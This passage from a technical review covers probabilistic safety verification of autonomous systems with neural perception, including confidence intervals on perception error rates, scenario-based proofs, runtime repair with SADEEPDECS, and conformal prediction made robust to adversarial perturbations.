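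Modelling repeated readings as independent can overstate the benefit of rejection. Suppose the robot could repeat a reading without delay until one passed the check, and then proceeded only on an all-clear. If the readings were independent, the error counts would give a collision probability of 1.8% and an expected time of 11.4 units. This is safer and faster than proceeding on every all-clear, and only 0.2 units slower than a robot with perfect perception. But the network receives only the other agent's position and motion, which would barely change between immediate readings. An input that failed the check would nearly always fail again, so the robot would gain almost nothing by repeating the reading.

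## Guarantees when test data are scarce or conditions change

PRISM's results are exact for the Markov chain it analyses, but engineers estimate the probabilities in that chain from a finite number of test inputs. If a test set happens to contain too few missed collisions, the calculated risk will be too low. A larger test set reduces this sampling error, but it doesn't correct errors caused by differences between the test inputs and the inputs in operation.

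### How far a count can be off

Of the 5,621 inputs in which the robot was on a collision course, 180 produced a false all-clear that passed the confidence check. This gives an estimated probability of 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 3.7%. (If the test were repeated many times with new inputs, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true probability.) If the robot proceeds only on all-clears that pass the check, its collision probability per trip could be anywhere from 1.0% to 1.3%, even if all the other counts were exact.

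Additional verifiers make these counts smaller. The table shows what happens if each new verifier splits the 180 missed collisions evenly.

| Verifiers | Missed collisions per group | Estimated probability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 3.2% | 2.8% to 3.7% |
| 3 | 45 | 0.80% | 0.58% to 1.07% |
| 5 | 11 | 0.20% | 0.10% to 0.35% |

As verifiers are added, the intervals get narrower in absolute terms but wider relative to the estimate, because DeepDECS always divides by all 5,621 inputs. The upper end is 1.3 times the lower end with one verifier and 3.6 times with five. The relative width matters more for the controller, because the risk after a given prediction is a ratio of such probabilities. Calinescu and colleagues suggest using a few verifiers, such as three or fewer, to keep the number of groups small.

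An error that never appears in testing may still be possible. If an error has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in m independent inputs is (1 − p)^m. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/m, so 3/m is an upper bound on the error's probability at 95% confidence. TaxiNet never reported a right turn on the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left, but the true rate of this error could still be as high as 0.14%. Only 398 images show the far left of the taxiway, so the bound for an error that never occurred there is 0.75%. To show that an error has a probability below one in a million, an engineer would need three million images without it. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that a formal proof about the network could rule out such errors.

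Both calculations assume independent inputs. Successive frames from one drive are nearly identical, so a thousand of them contain much less information than a thousand separate photographs.

### Carrying the intervals through the model

Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the taxiing aircraft's probabilities of failure. They used FACT, a model checker that takes the counts behind each estimated probability as well as the chain itself. FACT works in two stages:

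1. It treats the estimated probabilities as unknowns and derives a formula for the probability of failure. For the mobile robot, this would be the formula for C in terms of q₁ and q₂.
2. It computes intervals that contain all the unknowns at once with the chosen confidence, and then finds the smallest and largest values that the formula can take within them.

The true probability of failure lies between these two values with the chosen confidence, if the test images are independent samples of what the camera will see in operation.

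The formula quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of steps grows. PRISM computes a single estimate for a 30-step horizon in less than 0.1 seconds, but FACT could not get beyond four steps (three aircraft moves in this model) within two hours. FACT reached four steps only because Păsăreanu and colleagues removed every transition with a count of zero. With those transitions included, they obtained only one result, for excessive turning without the guard over three steps, and the intervals hardly changed.

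The removed transitions also make little difference to the risk of leaving the taxiway. Setting the probability of each unseen error to its 3/m bound in the published model raises the estimate for the unguarded aircraft only from 0.91% to about 0.93%, because the aircraft nearly always leaves the taxiway through errors that appear in the data. But if a system could fail only through an error absent from the data, removing that error would give an estimated failure probability of zero.

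By a rough hand calculation, the 95% interval for the 0.91% estimate is 0.8% to 1.0%. FACT's intervals are more conservative because they have to hold for all the unknowns together. Sampling error is still probably small compared with the effect of the guard, which lowers the estimate to 0.40%. FACT's intervals were also narrower with the guard, but those for the tiny probability that the guarded system aborts did not widen consistently as the confidence level rose. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect numerical problems in the optimiser.

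### Deliberately pessimistic perception models

An interval Markov decision process avoids the formula. Its transition probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers, and the model checker assumes the worst values within them. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds such a model for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The car brakes only when a network detects the obstacle, and it must stop at least 5 metres away.

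They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, count how often the network detects the obstacle in each, and compute a confidence interval for each bin's detection probability. To be 95% confident in all the intervals together, they divide the permitted 5% error probability by the number of bins.

These intervals cover only the average detection rate in a bin, and the rate at its far end may be lower. In a third step, Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a logistic regression curve to all the data, measure how much it changes within each bin, and widen that bin's interval by that amount on both sides.

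The size of the bins involves a trade-off. In one of their tests, the detection rate falls from 62% at 30 metres to 50% at 35 metres. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 images from this stretch and uses ordinary 95% intervals:

| Bin width | Images per bin | Sampling error | Widening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1,000 | ±3 points | ±12 points | ±15 points |
| 1 m | 200 | ±7 points | ±2.5 points | ±9 points |
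| 0.1 m | 20 | ±22 points | ±0.2 points | ±22 points |

The method yields a lower and an upper bound on the car's probability of stopping safely, and both hold with the chosen confidence. This guarantee assumes that the fitted curve varies at least as much within each bin as the true detection rate does. Cleaveland and colleagues found that this assumption largely held in their experiments, but they have no general argument for it.

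They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA with the object detector YOLO11 and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. The detection data came from 500 drives at 6 metres per second. In another 500 drives, which started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, the car crashed 330 times, so the true probability of stopping safely is about 34%. The computed bounds contained this value for every bin width, but without the widening step they did so only for small bins. An earlier method that uses the observed detection rates directly, without intervals, never produced a range that contained it.

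The result is encouraging because the speeds in the two sets of drives were so different. But the confidence intervals treat all 181,000 detection images as independent, even though they come from only 500 drives, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The widening step may have compensated for this. The bounds are also very loose when the bins are large.

### Errors that persist

A narrow confidence interval can be misleading if it describes an average over very different conditions. The 95% interval for TaxiNet's overall heading accuracy is 69.1% to 70.8%, but its accuracy is 91% on bright images and 54% on dark ones. More images with the same mix of lighting would narrow the interval further.

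The average error rate is especially misleading when the light stays the same for a while, because errors then come in runs. About 57% of the images are dark. If every image had the average error rate of 30%, the probability of three heading errors in a row would be 2.7%. If the light stays constant and errors are otherwise independent, the probability is 5.6%. For ten errors in a row, it rises from about 6 in a million to 250 in a million. When the error rate differs between lasting conditions, a chain that draws errors independently at the average rate will always understate the chance of such a run.

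An interval model can cover lasting darkness if its ranges include both the bright and the dark error rates, since the worst case then includes a drive that is dark throughout. Ranges based only on sampling error will not be that wide. An engineer could also make the probability of an error depend on whether the previous estimate was wrong, but this requires recorded drives instead of separate images and divides the counts into still smaller groups.

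### Proofs composed scenario by scenario

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* handles lasting conditions by building a separate chain for each. An expert must list the conditions and supply representative data for all of them. A scenario is one condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps (20 in the taxiing study). Errors within a scenario are still independent.

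For each scenario, PRISM computes how likely the system is to fail from every starting state, and where it is likely to end up otherwise. Multiplying these results as matrices gives the probability of failure for any known sequence of scenarios. For an aircraft that very probably starts centred and straight, the probability of failure is at most 32% if a bright scenario comes before a dark one, and at most 37% if the dark one comes first.

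If nobody knows the sequence in advance, a proof rule can still bound the risk. The engineer looks for a condition φ on the probabilities of the system's states with two properties. Whenever φ holds at the start of a scenario, the scenario fails with probability at most ε, and φ holds again at the end if the system has not failed. The probability of failure over k scenarios, in any order, is then at most

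1 − (1 − ε)^k.

In a small example from the paper, a scenario fails with probability 0.2 from one state and 0.1 from another, and φ requires that neither state have a probability above 0.7. The worst start gives 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17, so the risk over two scenarios is at most 31%. (The paper uses an ε of 0.15 here, which is too low.)

For the taxiing aircraft, ε can be as low as 1% if the light is always bright, which limits the risk over ten scenarios to 9.6%. If bright and dark scenarios can occur in any order, the study uses an ε of 30.6%, and the bound reaches 84% after only five scenarios. That bound is too weak to support a safety case, but it shows the designers that they have to improve the network's performance in the dark.

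The other case study is a simulated race car that estimates its position with a laser scanner. For tracks that combine left turns, right turns and straights in any order, the study proves an ε of 74% per segment. Without left turns, ε drops to 13%, and with only straights it is zero for a track of any length. The zero bound assumes that errors absent from the test data cannot occur. But the data contain only about 1,000 observations for each state, so an unseen error could still have a probability of 0.3% per step. The probability of such an error during a 30-step segment would then be up to 9%, although a single wrong estimate would not necessarily cause a crash.

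### Comparing a model with a new environment

Engineers may also want to use a system in a place the original data do not cover, such as another airport. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) combines an interval model with a check of whether the model fits the new place.

One method first builds a model from data collected in the original environment and computes a lower bound on the probability of safe behaviour. It then takes data from the new environment and, for each state, applies Bayes' rule to a uniform prior to find which error rates are plausible. The share of these plausible rates that fall within the model's ranges is the conformance confidence. The guarantee has two levels. With a confidence of, say, 70%, the model covers the new environment, and if it does, the system is safe with at least the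 computed probability.

Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that has to reach a waypoint. In the original environment, the agent succeeded in every run, but the verified lower bound was only 58%. In ten further environments, they added a constant offset to the agent's estimates, and its success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50%. The conformance confidence was between 65% and 78% in the original environment and zero in the other ten.

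However, the test included only large changes. Peper and colleagues counted an environment as changed only if its success rate was clearly below the verified 58%, and left out smaller offsets because they could not classify them. The experiment therefore does not show whether the check would detect a drop from 100% to 80%.

The reported confidence is also weaker than the one in their theorem, which requires the model to fit in every state. The experiments use the median over all states, because some states have so little data that the worst state's value would nearly always be very low. The model may therefore fit less well in up to half of the states, possibly including the most dangerous ones. Even the worst state's value would be too optimistic for the model as a whole. If the model had an independent 99% probability of fitting in each of the agent's 576 states, the probability of it fitting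 in all of them would be only 0.3%. The original model has a similar weakness, because the published algorithm does not divide the permitted error among the states, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues do.

The method was harder to apply to camera images. In the second case study, a car must build up speed to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from noisy images. Peper and colleagues verified a success probability of 99.9%, but the two starting states they name put the car close to the top, already at or near full speed. They describe scalability as the method's most obvious limitation.

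### Changes after deployment

DeepDECS assumes that the test set represents the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Conformal prediction needs a similar assumption about its calibration data. If conditions after deployment drift from those in the test data, the controller keeps running, but the probabilities proved for it no longer apply.

*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* presents SADEEPDECS, a version of DeepDECS that monitors the network during operation and replaces both the network and the controller when necessary. It measures the network's accuracy on the latest 1,000 inputs and repeats this check every 1,250. A repair starts if accuracy falls below 90%, or if the robot no longer meets its requirements of 90% safety and at most 15 units of time per trip. The repair has four steps:

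1. A second copy of the perception module retrains on the old data and the errors recorded since the last check.
2. If its accuracy on test data is below 80%, the system discards it and keeps the old network.
3. Otherwise, the system computes a new confusion matrix and uses PRISM to search for a new controller.
4. The two copies swap roles, and the new network and controller take over.

The monitor requires a record of which predictions were wrong. This is easy to obtain in a simulator, but when a real robot waits after a warning, no one can observe whether it would have collided.

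Overall accuracy can also hide a dangerous change. If a quarter of the inputs represent a collision course, a network that misses 40% of them and makes no other errors is still 90% accurate. By the formula for the DeepDECS robot, the robot would collide on 9% of trips, which is also within the safety limit. Neither condition would start a repair, even if the controller was designed for a network that misses far fewer collisions.

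The system reacts slowly to changes in conditions. In the paper's worked example, a change lowers the share of trips without a collision from 93.5% to 78.8%. If the system checks every 1,250 trips, and each trip takes about 11 seconds, nearly four hours can pass before it detects the change. At the new rate, the robot would collide about 265 times in that period. Retraining and searching for a controller take additional time, which the paper does not report.

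The old network and controller remain in use, without any safety guarantee, until the repair is complete. The second copy keeps the robot available during the repair but does not make it safer.

Both experiments started with a network trained on a very small region of the input space and ran for about 150,000 steps. In one, the inputs came from the whole space, and in the other they drifted gradually. The table gives the averages.

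| Inputs | Method | Accuracy | Trips without collision | Time per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole space | SADEEPDECS | 85.9% | 90.5% | 11.9 |
| Whole space | No repair | 68.6% | 78.6% | 11.8 |
| Whole space | Random guesses | 50.1% | 81.2% | 14.3 |
| Gradual drift | SADEEPDECS | 80.2% | 91.3% | 12.0 |
| Gradual drift | No repair | 70.6% | 82.5% | 11.8 |
| Gradual drift | Random guesses | 50.0% | 84.1% | 14.4 |

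Repair clearly helps, and a robot with an outdated network can be less safe than one that guesses at random, though the guessing robot also waits more. But SADEEPDECS meets the 90% safety requirement only on average and by a small margin, and its performance fluctuated when the inputs drifted. Its average accuracy is below 90%, the threshold for triggering a repair, so it must have spent much of the time using a network that its own monitor would reject.

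A more cautious design could switch to a safe policy as soon as the monitor detects a problem. The mobile robot, for instance, could always wait until no other agent is nearby, though its trips would take much longer. Switching policies would not help during the hours before the monitor detects the change, so the system would also need more frequent checks.

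## Verified output bounds and conformal prediction

A controller can use a true-or-false verification result to decide when to be cautious, but steering an aircraft also requires a bound on how far the estimated position may be from the true one. Many verifiers already compute a range of outputs to reach that result. This range bounds how much the output can change when the image changes, but not how far the output can be from the true position.

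### From an output range to a safety check

In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose a check that runs during operation. They assume that each pixel of the camera image is off by at most δ. A verifier computes a range that contains the network's output for every image within that limit. The error bound η is the largest distance from the true state to any point in this range. The verifier starts with intervals, tightens them with linear relaxations, and then encodes selected neurons exactly in mixed-integer programs. To save time, each program covers only a few preceding layers.

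Converting the output range to an error bound relies on the strong assumption that the network returns exactly the true state on an undisturbed image. TaxiNet's position estimate is off by 1.2 metres on average without added disturbance, so an engineer would have to add a bound on that error to η. Wang and colleagues note that their method allows for this, but that such a bound is very hard to derive.

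For a linear system with a linear controller, η enters the safety check through a short recursion. Let X_k be a set that contains every state the system can be in at step k. Then

X_{k+1} = (A + BK)·X_k ⊕ (−BK)·[−η, η] ⊕ E·W.

The matrices A and B describe how the current state and the control input affect the next state, K holds the controller's gains, and E·W is the effect of outside disturbances. The symbol ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of another. The middle term is the effect of perception error, which the controller multiplies by K, so higher gains pass on more of the error. The system is safe over the chosen horizon if no X_k contains an unsafe state.

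Wang and colleagues apply the recursion to an electric motor whose shaft speed and current must both stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Both estimates start at 0.45, and the perception error and the outside disturbance can each reach 0.05. They check four controllers, all stable in the long run, over 15 steps of 20 milliseconds, and three pass. The fourth fails because it raises the voltage when the shaft speed is positive, so the current rises before it falls. The true current may already be 0.5 at the start, so this rise can push it over the limit.

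For one of the successful controllers, they also vary η and can prove safety for values up to 0.05, but not for 0.1 or above. The proof fails at 0.1 regardless of the controller, because with an estimate of 0.45 and an error of 0.1, the motor may be outside the safe range before the first step.

A separate experiment tests the perception half of the method on a network that outputs a number near 0 for an even handwritten digit and near 1 for an odd one. When each pixel can be off by 0.01, the verified range extends on average 0.10 below and 0.11 above the undisturbed output, and the largest values over 100 images are 0.25 below and 0.29 above. The network's outputs span 1.28, so the average bound is about 8% of the scale in either direction and the largest is over 20%, while the motor could tolerate only 5% of its own scale. The two tasks are too different to compare closely, but bounds this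 loose would probably be of little use for the motor. Wang and colleagues attribute the large values to over-approximation in the verifier.

The verifier analyses images close to the current one, but the recursion uses the resulting η for all 15 steps. Reusing η this way is valid only if every later image also lies in the set the verifier analysed.

### Bounding the error itself

Yang and Rinard do not need to assume a perfect network, because their model of the road and camera supplies the true state for every image. Their algorithm, Tiler, has five steps:

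1. Divide the possible states into small tiles. In the road example, each tile spans 0.1 units of sideways offset and 0.1 degrees of viewing angle.
2. Record the range [l, u] of true values in each tile.
3. Compute the range of brightness that each pixel can take as the camera moves within the tile. Together, these ranges form a box that contains every image from the tile.
4. Use a verifier to find the range [l′, u′] of the network's outputs over the box.
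5. Take max(u′ − l, u − l′) as the tile's error bound.

For example, if the true offset in a tile lies between 10.0 and 10.1 and the network's output lies between 9.6 and 11.2, the error is at most 11.2 − 10.0 = 1.2.

The road example has offsets from −40 to 40 units and angles from −60 to 60 degrees, which gives 960,000 tiles with four optimisation problems each. Solving them took about 15 hours on 40 processors. The results prove that the offset error never exceeds 12.66 units and the angle error never exceeds 7.13 degrees. The largest errors that Yang and Rinard found by sampling were 9.12 units and 4.08 degrees, so the bounds are reasonably tight.

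For 99% of the states, the offset bound is below 2.65 units. A controller that assumed an error of 12.66 units everywhere would therefore be far too cautious most of the time. Tiler stores the boxes, so the system can find the ones that contain a new image and use the largest of their error bounds. The model cannot produce an image that lies in none of the boxes, so the system can flag such an image as outside the guarantee.

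When the noise has no fixed limit, the bound holds only with some probability. In a second example, a laser scanner takes 1,024 distance measurements with normally distributed noise. Yang and Rinard widen each measurement's range by five standard deviations on both sides, so the box contains a full reading with probability above 99.9%.

Tiler's main limitation is the number of states it has to cover. If the camera's height could also take 100 values, the same calculation would need about 1,500 hours. Varying the light or adding other vehicles to the road would multiply the number of tiles again.

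Ladner and colleagues also divide the possible camera poses into boxes and enclose the images that each box can produce. They then use the camera image to rule out poses, without a perception network. In a simulated landing, this left an average of 0.16% to 0.64% of the pose space's volume, depending on the target runway marking. Even 0.16% can be a loose bound, because a pose has six dimensions and a box with that volume can span a third of the range in each.

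The true pose was in the computed set for all 100 simulated images and all 138 real images of a road sign. However, the limit on noisy pixels for the real images was chosen empirically, so another camera or setting may need a different one. Each landing image also took two to three seconds to process, and an aircraft on approach flies well over 100 metres in that time.

### Conformal prediction

Where no such model of the sensor exists, conformal prediction can derive an error bound from labelled data. The engineer sets aside n calibration images that played no part in training and computes a score for each, such as the distance between the estimated and the true position. To be right with probability 1 − α, the method sorts the scores and takes the one at position

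k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold q, where the brackets mean rounding up. *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (2026) uses this rule for robots that map their surroundings while working out their own position.

Suppose there are 19 calibration images and the target is 90%. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 2.1 metres, the true position for a new image lies within 2.1 metres of the estimate with probability at least 90%. This is because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the errors are ranked, and in 18 of those places it does not exceed the threshold. For 99%, the engineer would need at least 99 calibration images.

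The argument assumes nothing about the network or the shape of the error distribution, but it requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable.

For a classifier, the score of label y on image x can be S(x, y) = 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to y. The prediction set contains every label whose score is at most q. Suppose q is 0.85 and a network gives "left" a probability of 0.55, "straight" 0.35 and "right" 0.10. The scores are 0.45, 0.65 and 0.90, so the prediction set contains "left" and "straight".

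Coverage is the share of new images whose prediction set contains the true label, and the guarantee applies only to average coverage across all images. If 43% of a taxiing aircraft's images are bright and have 99% coverage, coverage on the dark ones could be as low as 83% while the average is still 90%.

The conformal guarantee also averages over sets of every size. A designer might let a robot proceed whenever the set contains a single label, and use this as one of the checks in DeepDECS. But if half of the sets contain every label, and are therefore always right, the single-label sets need to be right only 80% of the time for the average to reach 90%. This lower accuracy would show up in DeepDECS's error counts but not in the conformal guarantee.

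### How disturbances break the guarantee

A disturbed image is not exchangeable with undisturbed calibration images, so its score can exceed the threshold with probability greater than α. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Gendler and colleagues with demonstrating this failure in 2022.

Jeary and colleagues measured how much attacks on the input reduce coverage for networks that predict a numerical range. The networks predicted the total reward that simulated moving agents would collect over five steps. With a target of 90%, coverage in one scenario fell to 87% when an attacker could change each input by up to 0.01, and to 75% when the limit was 0.04.

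Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction (VRCP) restores the guarantee by using a verifier to account for every disturbance of size up to ε. The verifier can run either on each new image or in advance on the calibration images.

### Verifying each new image

The run-time version keeps the ordinary threshold q. For the received image x̃ and each label y, a verifier computes a lower bound on the score over all images within distance ε:

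s_low(x̃, y) ≤ min S(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x̃‖ ≤ ε.

The prediction set is then {y : s_low(x̃, y) ≤ q}. In the example above, suppose the verifier finds that the probability of "right" could be as high as 0.18 on a nearby image. The lowest score for "right" is 0.82, which is below the threshold of 0.85, so the set includes "right".

To prove coverage, let x be the undisturbed image, which the system never receives. Since x̃ is within ε of x, the verifier's search region around x̃ contains x. For the true label y, this means s_low(x̃, y) ≤ S(x, y). Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees S(x, y) ≤ q with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever this holds, y is in the set.

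The search region has to contain the undisturbed images that could have become the received image. With a symmetric distance, these are the same images that the received one could become, but Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explain in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that one-sided disturbances need a reversed region. For instance, if glare can only brighten pixels, the verifier has to search darker images.

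### Verifying the calibration images

The other version of VRCP moves the verifier's work to the design phase. For each calibration image x_i with label y_i, the verifier computes an upper bound on the score:

s_high,i ≥ max S(x′, y_i) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x_i‖ ≤ ε.

Applying the usual rule to these higher scores gives a higher threshold, q_high. At run time, the system uses the ordinary score of the received image, and the prediction set is {y : S(x̃, y) ≤ q_high}. If the threshold in the example rises from 0.85 to 0.92, the set again includes "right", which has a score of 0.90.

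The guarantee holds because the disturbed image's score cannot exceed the highest score around the undisturbed image, and this highest score is exchangeable with those of the calibration images. Jeary and colleagues prove the guarantee for independent draws, but exchangeable images are enough, because the highest score is calculated the same way for every image.

This reasoning requires undisturbed calibration images from the same distribution as the undisturbed images in operation. The engineer must also choose ε and the distance measure before calibrating, and must calibrate again to allow a larger disturbance. The run-time version can use a different ε for every image.

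The two versions also behave differently if conditions change. Suppose the network is much less stable in fog, and the calibration data contain no foggy images. A run-time verifier will find wider bounds on foggy images and return larger sets, but q_high does not change. Neither version's guarantee is valid in this case, because the network may also make more errors on undisturbed images.

### Coverage and set size in tests

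On image classifiers, Jeary and colleagues compared VRCP with smoothing-based methods, which average the score over many noisy copies of an image and correct for the largest possible disturbance. The target was 90% coverage against attacks of Euclidean size up to 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on the other datasets. Each entry gives the coverage and the average number of labels per set.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | TinyImageNet (200 labels) |
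|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.8%, 1.7 | 89.0%, 6.7 | 88.6%, 38.2 |
| Smoothing (RSCP+) | 100%, 10 | 100%, 100 | 100%, 200 |
| Smoothing with transformed scores | 98.3%, 8.4 | 92.5%, 26.4 | 93.1%, 90.6 |
| VRCP, run time | 98.6%, 4.5 | 97.1%, 22.5 | 95.8%, 72.5 |
| VRCP, calibration | 99.5%, 5.0 | 98.3%, 23.7 | 96.5%, 77.8 |

Plain smoothing returns every possible label, so its sets always contain the correct one but don't narrow down the options. Transforming the scores helps, but the result depends heavily on which images the engineer sets aside to fit the transformation, and some choices still produce sets with every label. VRCP gives smaller sets that vary little from one data split to the next. The comparison may somewhat understate how well smoothing performs, since smoothing works best on networks trained with noisy images, and Jeary and colleagues describe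 only random crops and flips in training.

The attacks lowered the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction to at most 2.2 percentage points below the target, but protecting against them made the prediction sets 1.9 to 3.5 times as large. An engineer could restore 90% coverage against these particular attacks with a much smaller increase in set size by calibrating for about 93%, but this would not guarantee coverage against a stronger attack with the same perturbation size.

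The disturbances are also tiny. A Euclidean change of 0.03, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, is about a seventh of one brightness step per value. VRCP also works when the limit applies to each pixel separately, which the smoothing methods in this comparison cannot handle. The limit in that test, however, was 0.001, or a quarter of a brightness step. Guarantees against such small disturbances cover slight sensor noise and small targeted changes, but not a change in lighting.

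Verification took about 0.5 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 seconds on the larger CIFAR-100 network. The run-time version is therefore too slow for a camera that takes ten images per second. The calibration version would take about nine hours to verify 4,500 CIFAR-100 images, but it adds no time during operation, and its sets are only 5% to 13% larger.

### Loose bounds enlarge the sets

VRCP works with any sound verifier, because the proofs need only a valid lower or upper bound on the score. If the bounds are loose, coverage stays above the target but the sets grow, and with very loose bounds every set contains every label. Suppose the true maximum probability of "right" near the received image is 0.12. A complete verifier would find a lowest score of 0.88 and leave "right" out of the set. A looser verifier that reports a maximum probability of 0.18 would give a lowest score of 0.82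 and include it.

The size of the sets therefore shows how good the verifier is for a given network. Coverage well above 90%, as in the table, comes from loose bounds and from attacks weaker than the worst possible one, and this measure cannot separate the two causes.

An unsound verifier can instead reduce coverage. If it returned invalid bounds on 1% of received images, the run-time version could lose at most one percentage point of coverage, since a miss requires either an invalid bound or an unusually high score on the undisturbed image. In the calibration version, 45 invalid bounds among 4,500 images would also reduce coverage by at most about one point. However, an attacker who knew of a bug could exploit it much more often at run time.

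### Cheap bounds from Lipschitz networks

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, replace the verifier with a single subtraction. If the network has the Lipschitz constant L_n and the formula that turns its output into a score has the constant L_s, a disturbance of size ε can change the score by at most L_n × L_s × ε. They build networks for which L_n is 1 and use the score

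S(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((f_y(x) − b) / T),

where f_y is the network's output for label y, b and T are constants, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For this score, L_s is 1/(4T). With T = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the score can change by at most 0.05.

Because this allowance is the same for every image, lowering each new score by 0.05 has the same effect as raising the threshold by 0.05. The two versions of VRCP are therefore the same method here, and it takes hardly any more time than ordinary conformal prediction. Adding ε to f_y before applying the sigmoid would tighten the bound without extra computation, and the resulting sets would never be larger. This is because the sigmoid is steepest in the middle, so 1/(4T) overestimates the change elsewhere.

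Massena and colleagues report smaller prediction sets than VRCP and the smoothing methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Part of the gain comes from training their networks to be robust, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bounding method.

Their method also runs on ImageNet, a collection of large photographs with 1,000 labels, where they could not apply VRCP. With ε = 0.02 and a coverage target of 90%, the sets had 97.4% coverage and contained 111 labels on average, at 0.012 seconds per image. CAS, a smoothing method that used 1,024 noisy copies of each image, took 7.9 seconds per image and returned all 1,000 labels. A set of 111 labels is a clear improvement, but few controllers could act on it. The method is also limited to Euclidean disturbances. It applies to any network whose Lipschitz constant can be computed, but estimates for ordinary networks are very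 loose, so Massena and colleagues tested only networks designed to have a small constant.

The same bounds can also be used to audit ordinary prediction sets instead of enlarging them. Massena and colleagues use a separate set of labelled images to count how often the true label would stay in the ordinary set under the worst disturbance. Correcting this count for sampling error gives a lower bound on coverage that holds for every ε at once with a chosen probability. A designer can then keep the small sets and plan for the coverage that remains. The images must be separate from the calibration data, because an earlier bound by Gendler and colleagues reused that data and turned out to be wrong.

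Smoothing has become cheaper too. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy of each image. As Zargarbashi and colleagues explain the idea, the engineer adds random noise of standard deviation σ to the calibration images and to each new image, and calibrates for the stricter error rate

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

where r is the size of the disturbance and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A disturbance of size r can then raise the error rate to α at most. With α = 10%, r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the stricter rate is 3.7%. The published results fit this calculation, with coverage of 96.4% and 34 labels per set at r = 0.25. At r = 0.06 the sets contain 14 labels, and at r = 0.37 they contain 58.

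### What is certain and what is only probable

These guarantees differ in the disturbances and images they cover. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) distinguishes worst-case coverage, which holds for every disturbance up to a given size, from weaker coverage that holds only on average over random disturbances.

| Guarantee | Disturbances covered | Images covered | Refers to the true state |
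|---|---|---|---|
| Verified output range (Wang and colleagues) | All within the limit | The current image | Only if the network is otherwise perfect |
| Tiled error bound (Yang and Rinard) | All that the sensor model allows | All that the model can produce | Yes |
| Ordinary conformal prediction | Only those typical of the calibration data | A chosen share | Yes |
| Average-case robust conformal prediction | A random disturbance | A chosen share | Yes |
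| VRCP and the Lipschitz version | All within the limit | A chosen share | Yes |

Jeary and colleagues' proofs show that for at least 90% of undisturbed images, VRCP's prediction set contains the true label under all permitted disturbances at once. This worst-case guarantee is stronger than the one they state, which is that the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 90% for any one disturbance. Under the stronger guarantee, if a stationary camera takes ten slightly noisy images of one scene, all ten sets contain the true label with a probability of at least 90%. If each set instead had an independent 10% risk of being wrong, at least one would be wrong 65% of the time.

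In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine a verifier with conformal prediction but guarantee only the average case. Their robot arm uses a network that turns camera images directly into movement commands. The camera may have shifted by up to 1 millimetre and 1 degree along each axis. They draw one random shift for each of 200 starting situations and record the largest change in the commands. For 99% coverage, the conformal rule sets the bound at the 199th smallest of these 200 changes, which is the second largest.

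Huang and colleagues use the verifier during training, penalising the network for wide verified output ranges. This reduced the median bound on the change in commands from 0.191 to 0.111, and coverage on 100 new situations was 99% to 100%. The bound applies to a random camera shift, so the worst shift within the limits could still cause a larger change. The change is also measured against the commands from an unshifted camera, and those commands may be wrong.

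Zargarbashi and colleagues combine worst-case disturbances with average-case images in true-or-false robustness checks. Their method, ProxC, replaces a smoothing certificate with a check that takes less computation. It uses calibration data to limit false approvals, in which the check approves an image even though a disturbance has changed the prediction. On ImageNet, the original certificate needs 2,000 runs of the network per image and approves 70% of images. ProxC needs 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the label, and approves 56%. With the limit on false approvals set at 5%, the measured rate was 2.3%.

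The 5% limit on false approvals is a share of all images, not just the approved ones, so if the check approves 56% of images, up to 9% of its approvals could be false. The true rate may also exceed the limit if the calibration set is unrepresentative by chance.

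## Carrying a bound on perception error through the controller

Suppose a car drives towards a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2a) = 25 metres to stop, so with perfect perception the controller can wait until the obstacle is 25 metres away. If the estimated distance can be off by up to e metres, the controller must brake as soon as the estimate falls to 25 + e metres.

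With e = 2, the car brakes at an estimate of 27 metres, when the true distance is anywhere from 25 to 29. It therefore stops between 0 and 4 metres short of the obstacle. Because the sign of the error is unknown to the controller, an error bound of e can make the car stop up to 2e metres short.

The effect of an error also depends on the state. If the estimated speed can be 1 metre per second too low, the stopping margin grows by 2.6 metres at 20 metres per second, but by only 1.3 metres at 10.

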